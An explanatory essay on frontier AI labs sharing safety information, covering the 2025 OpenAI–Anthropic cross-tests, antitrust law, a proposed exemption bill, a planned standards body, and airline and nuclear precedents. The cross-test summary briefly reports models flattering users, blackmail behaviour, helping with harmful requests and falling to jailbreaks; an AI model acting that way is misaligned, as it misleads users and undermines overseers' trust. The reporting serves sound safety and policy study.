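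In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved.

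| Tester | Subject of the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Flattery, blackmail and similar behaviour | o3 did as well as Claude Opus 4 or better; most models sometimes flattered users |
| OpenAI | Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | The Claude models did well |
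| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | The Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Invented facts | The Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |

VentureBeat concluded that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models. The results on invented facts may have been more useful to the labs, because they showed that the two companies had balanced caution and helpfulness in opposite ways.

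A lab's own tests tend to find the faults its staff already worry about, so a rival's tests can reveal faults they missed. But the exercise doesn't show whether either company changed anything as a result. OpenAI had replaced its main models with GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and neither seems to have published a second round. Relations were already strained when the results came out. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude weeks earlier, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

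Labs can do some testing of rivals' models without an agreement. Anthropic tested several rivals' models for blackmail on its own, and anyone can run its auditing tool, Petri, on a public model. But a lab needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one with its external safeguards relaxed.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition, whether its benefits to competition outweigh that harm, and whether the firms could have achieved the same benefits with a less restrictive agreement.

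Under antitrust law's rule of reason, two labs can't justify a deal that suppresses competition just by showing that it makes AI safer. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because that test concerns effects on competition.

Sharing a way to test models is very different from agreeing to slow down:

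| Agreement between labs | Effect on competition | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Share a test for knowledge of biological weapons | Very little, since each lab still decides what to release and when | Probably lawful |
| Require the same minimum tests before any release | Could exclude small rivals if the tests are needlessly expensive | Depends on the details, under the rule of reason |
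| Hold back all new models for 90 days | Customers have fewer products to choose from | Risky, and possibly illegal in itself |

The third kind of agreement could have benefits. A recent executive order asks labs to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which several labs would each prefer to give it longer but fear losing customers to the others. They could solve this by all agreeing to wait, but antitrust law is strictest about this sort of agreement.

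Legal uncertainty can also deter companies from sharing information they could lawfully share. Lawfare argues that the perception that regulators might act is enough to put off a cautious company. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that attackers may already be using. A busy researcher who has to consult a lawyer first may also not bother to warn anyone.

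Antitrust law also gives labs a convenient excuse not to cooperate. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation too. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, told the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) that companies which could coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The Forum's members have swapped jailbreaks since 2025 with their lawyers' approval, so existing law evidently allows a good deal of sharing.

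In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, and cited the airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together. These positions are compatible if labs can already share tests and standards but would need an exemption to agree on a slowdown.

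### The proposed exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and assistance on serious AI security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The exemption would therefore cover both safety knowledge and the defence of capabilities.

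The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal.

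The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public. Customers might never learn that several labs had agreed to hold back a model, or why, and a smaller competitor would find the agreement hard to challenge. The main protection against abuse would be the department's power to ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the overall risk.

The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that competitors could share information about cyber threats. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, so Congress passed a statutory exemption in 2015. A Just Security article argues that AI needs the same treatment, though it was written by people who support the bill and helped develop the proposal.

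Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. On 15 September, Bloomberg's article in Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported that lawmakers had added it to the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year. It isn't clear whether the exemption survived the later negotiations, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law. Bloomberg called the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 slim, partly because President Trump opposed restrictions on AI.

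In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI labs that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but that agency guidance would help. Of the seven responses quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), only one was open to an exemption. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that keep out competitors. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete.

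The experts' preference for guidance seems right for sharing tests, warnings and methods, because labs need little more than reassurance to share them. Guidance would be less help to labs that want to slow down together, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation to set common safety standards. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing it before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026.

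Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved in their AI safety group. A draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more. By late September, the labs planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). No launch had become public by early December.

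The proposed body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define what counts as keeping a voluntary safety promise, and certify auditors. The Forum's agreement mostly helps labs learn about dangers. Common standards could also affect whether labs adopt a safety test, because they would have to use it to meet the standards.

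The standards' effect will depend on enforcement. The planners modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers. The law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs haven't set out what powers their own body would have. If it can only expel members, a lab that dislikes a standard can simply leave.

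The founders don't expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers at first, though they might later if those developers' models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to newcomers who had no part in writing its standards. A bigger problem for the spread of safety practices is that a body covering only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly help three labs that already publish safety policies and employ large safety teams.

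### How American airlines came to pool their mistakes

The Forum has named aviation and nuclear energy as industries that AI labs could learn from. Firms in both industries began sharing information after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped making the same mistake in the same place. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA pilots.

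The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Few did, since the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days.

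Airlines took longer to pool their own data. A 1996 law let the FAA keep safety information secret if airlines supplied it voluntarily. Since 2007, airlines have contributed flight recordings and staff reports to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data. An airline can compare its record with the pooled figures but can't look up a named competitor, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment.

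Flying became much safer over this period, though it is hard to say how much sharing contributed. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It attributes this partly to a joint safety team of government and industry that studied accidents and incidents, and partly to new aircraft and regulations. Most of the decline came before the shared database existed.

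People don't always act on good data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there, including 85 very near misses. The FAA already had this information but had not moved the helicopter route, so in the terms used for AI labs, there had been thousands of disclosures without adoption.

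### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling, but they noticed the problem in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but the company hadn't done so by March 1979. That month, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake with the same type of reactor, and part of the core melted.

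Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against all of them. They also had money at stake, because by law, if a serious accident exhausts the owner's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay for the damage. Their share can now exceed $100 million per reactor.

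The institute circulates reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes. About every two years it also sends a team, including staff from other companies, to each plant to watch people work and grade the plant. The visiting staff take what they learn back to their own companies, so tacit knowledge can spread in both directions. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The federal regulator can read the reports, but the public can't.

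The grades didn't always work by themselves. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1980, when a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Stricter regulation and longer experience also contributed, so we can't tell from these figures how much the institute achieved alone. The institute also missed some problems, including one at Davis-Besse,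 where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

### Which of these conditions do AI labs meet?

| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear operators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock that made firms share | The 1974 crash | Three Mile Island | In part: the 2026 Hugging Face breach, which was far less serious |
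| Firms suffer from a rival's accident | Yes, if passengers stop flying | Yes, through regulation and shared liability | Through reputation, but not shared liability |
| Direct competition | Yes, mostly on price and service | Little in 1979, when most were local monopolies | Intense |
| A trusted holder of the information | NASA and MITRE | The institute | The Forum, which its members run |
| Legal protection for sharing | Strong | Strong | Weak while the exemption isn't law |
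| Coverage of the industry | Nearly all American airlines | Every American operator | Six American companies |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Yes | No dedicated federal regulator |

The condition for sharing that AI labs come closest to meeting is that firms suffer from a rival's accident. A disaster at one lab would probably damage them all, and their chief executives say so. Airlines and nuclear operators could discuss an accident without revealing how to build a better aircraft or reactor, because other companies mostly designed those. But a lab both designs and operates its models, so a full account of what went wrong may reveal how it trains them. This is a reason to expect labs to share jailbreaks more freely than explanations of why a model learned to deceive.

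Some of the missing conditions would be easy to supply. The Forum could hand its records to an independent organisation, as the airlines did, and that organisation could publish the number of warnings and fixes without naming anyone. Admitting SpaceXAI, Mistral and smaller developers would also be fairly simple. Including Chinese labs would be much harder while American labs are trying to stop them from distilling American models.

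Getting a lab to act on a warning is harder. Regulators could ground aircraft or close nuclear plants, and insurers could charge careless nuclear operators more, so neither industry relied on goodwill alone. The compulsory insurer that Trout proposes for AI would have similar influence. The Forum currently imposes no publicly visible penalty on a lab that ignores a warning received through it.
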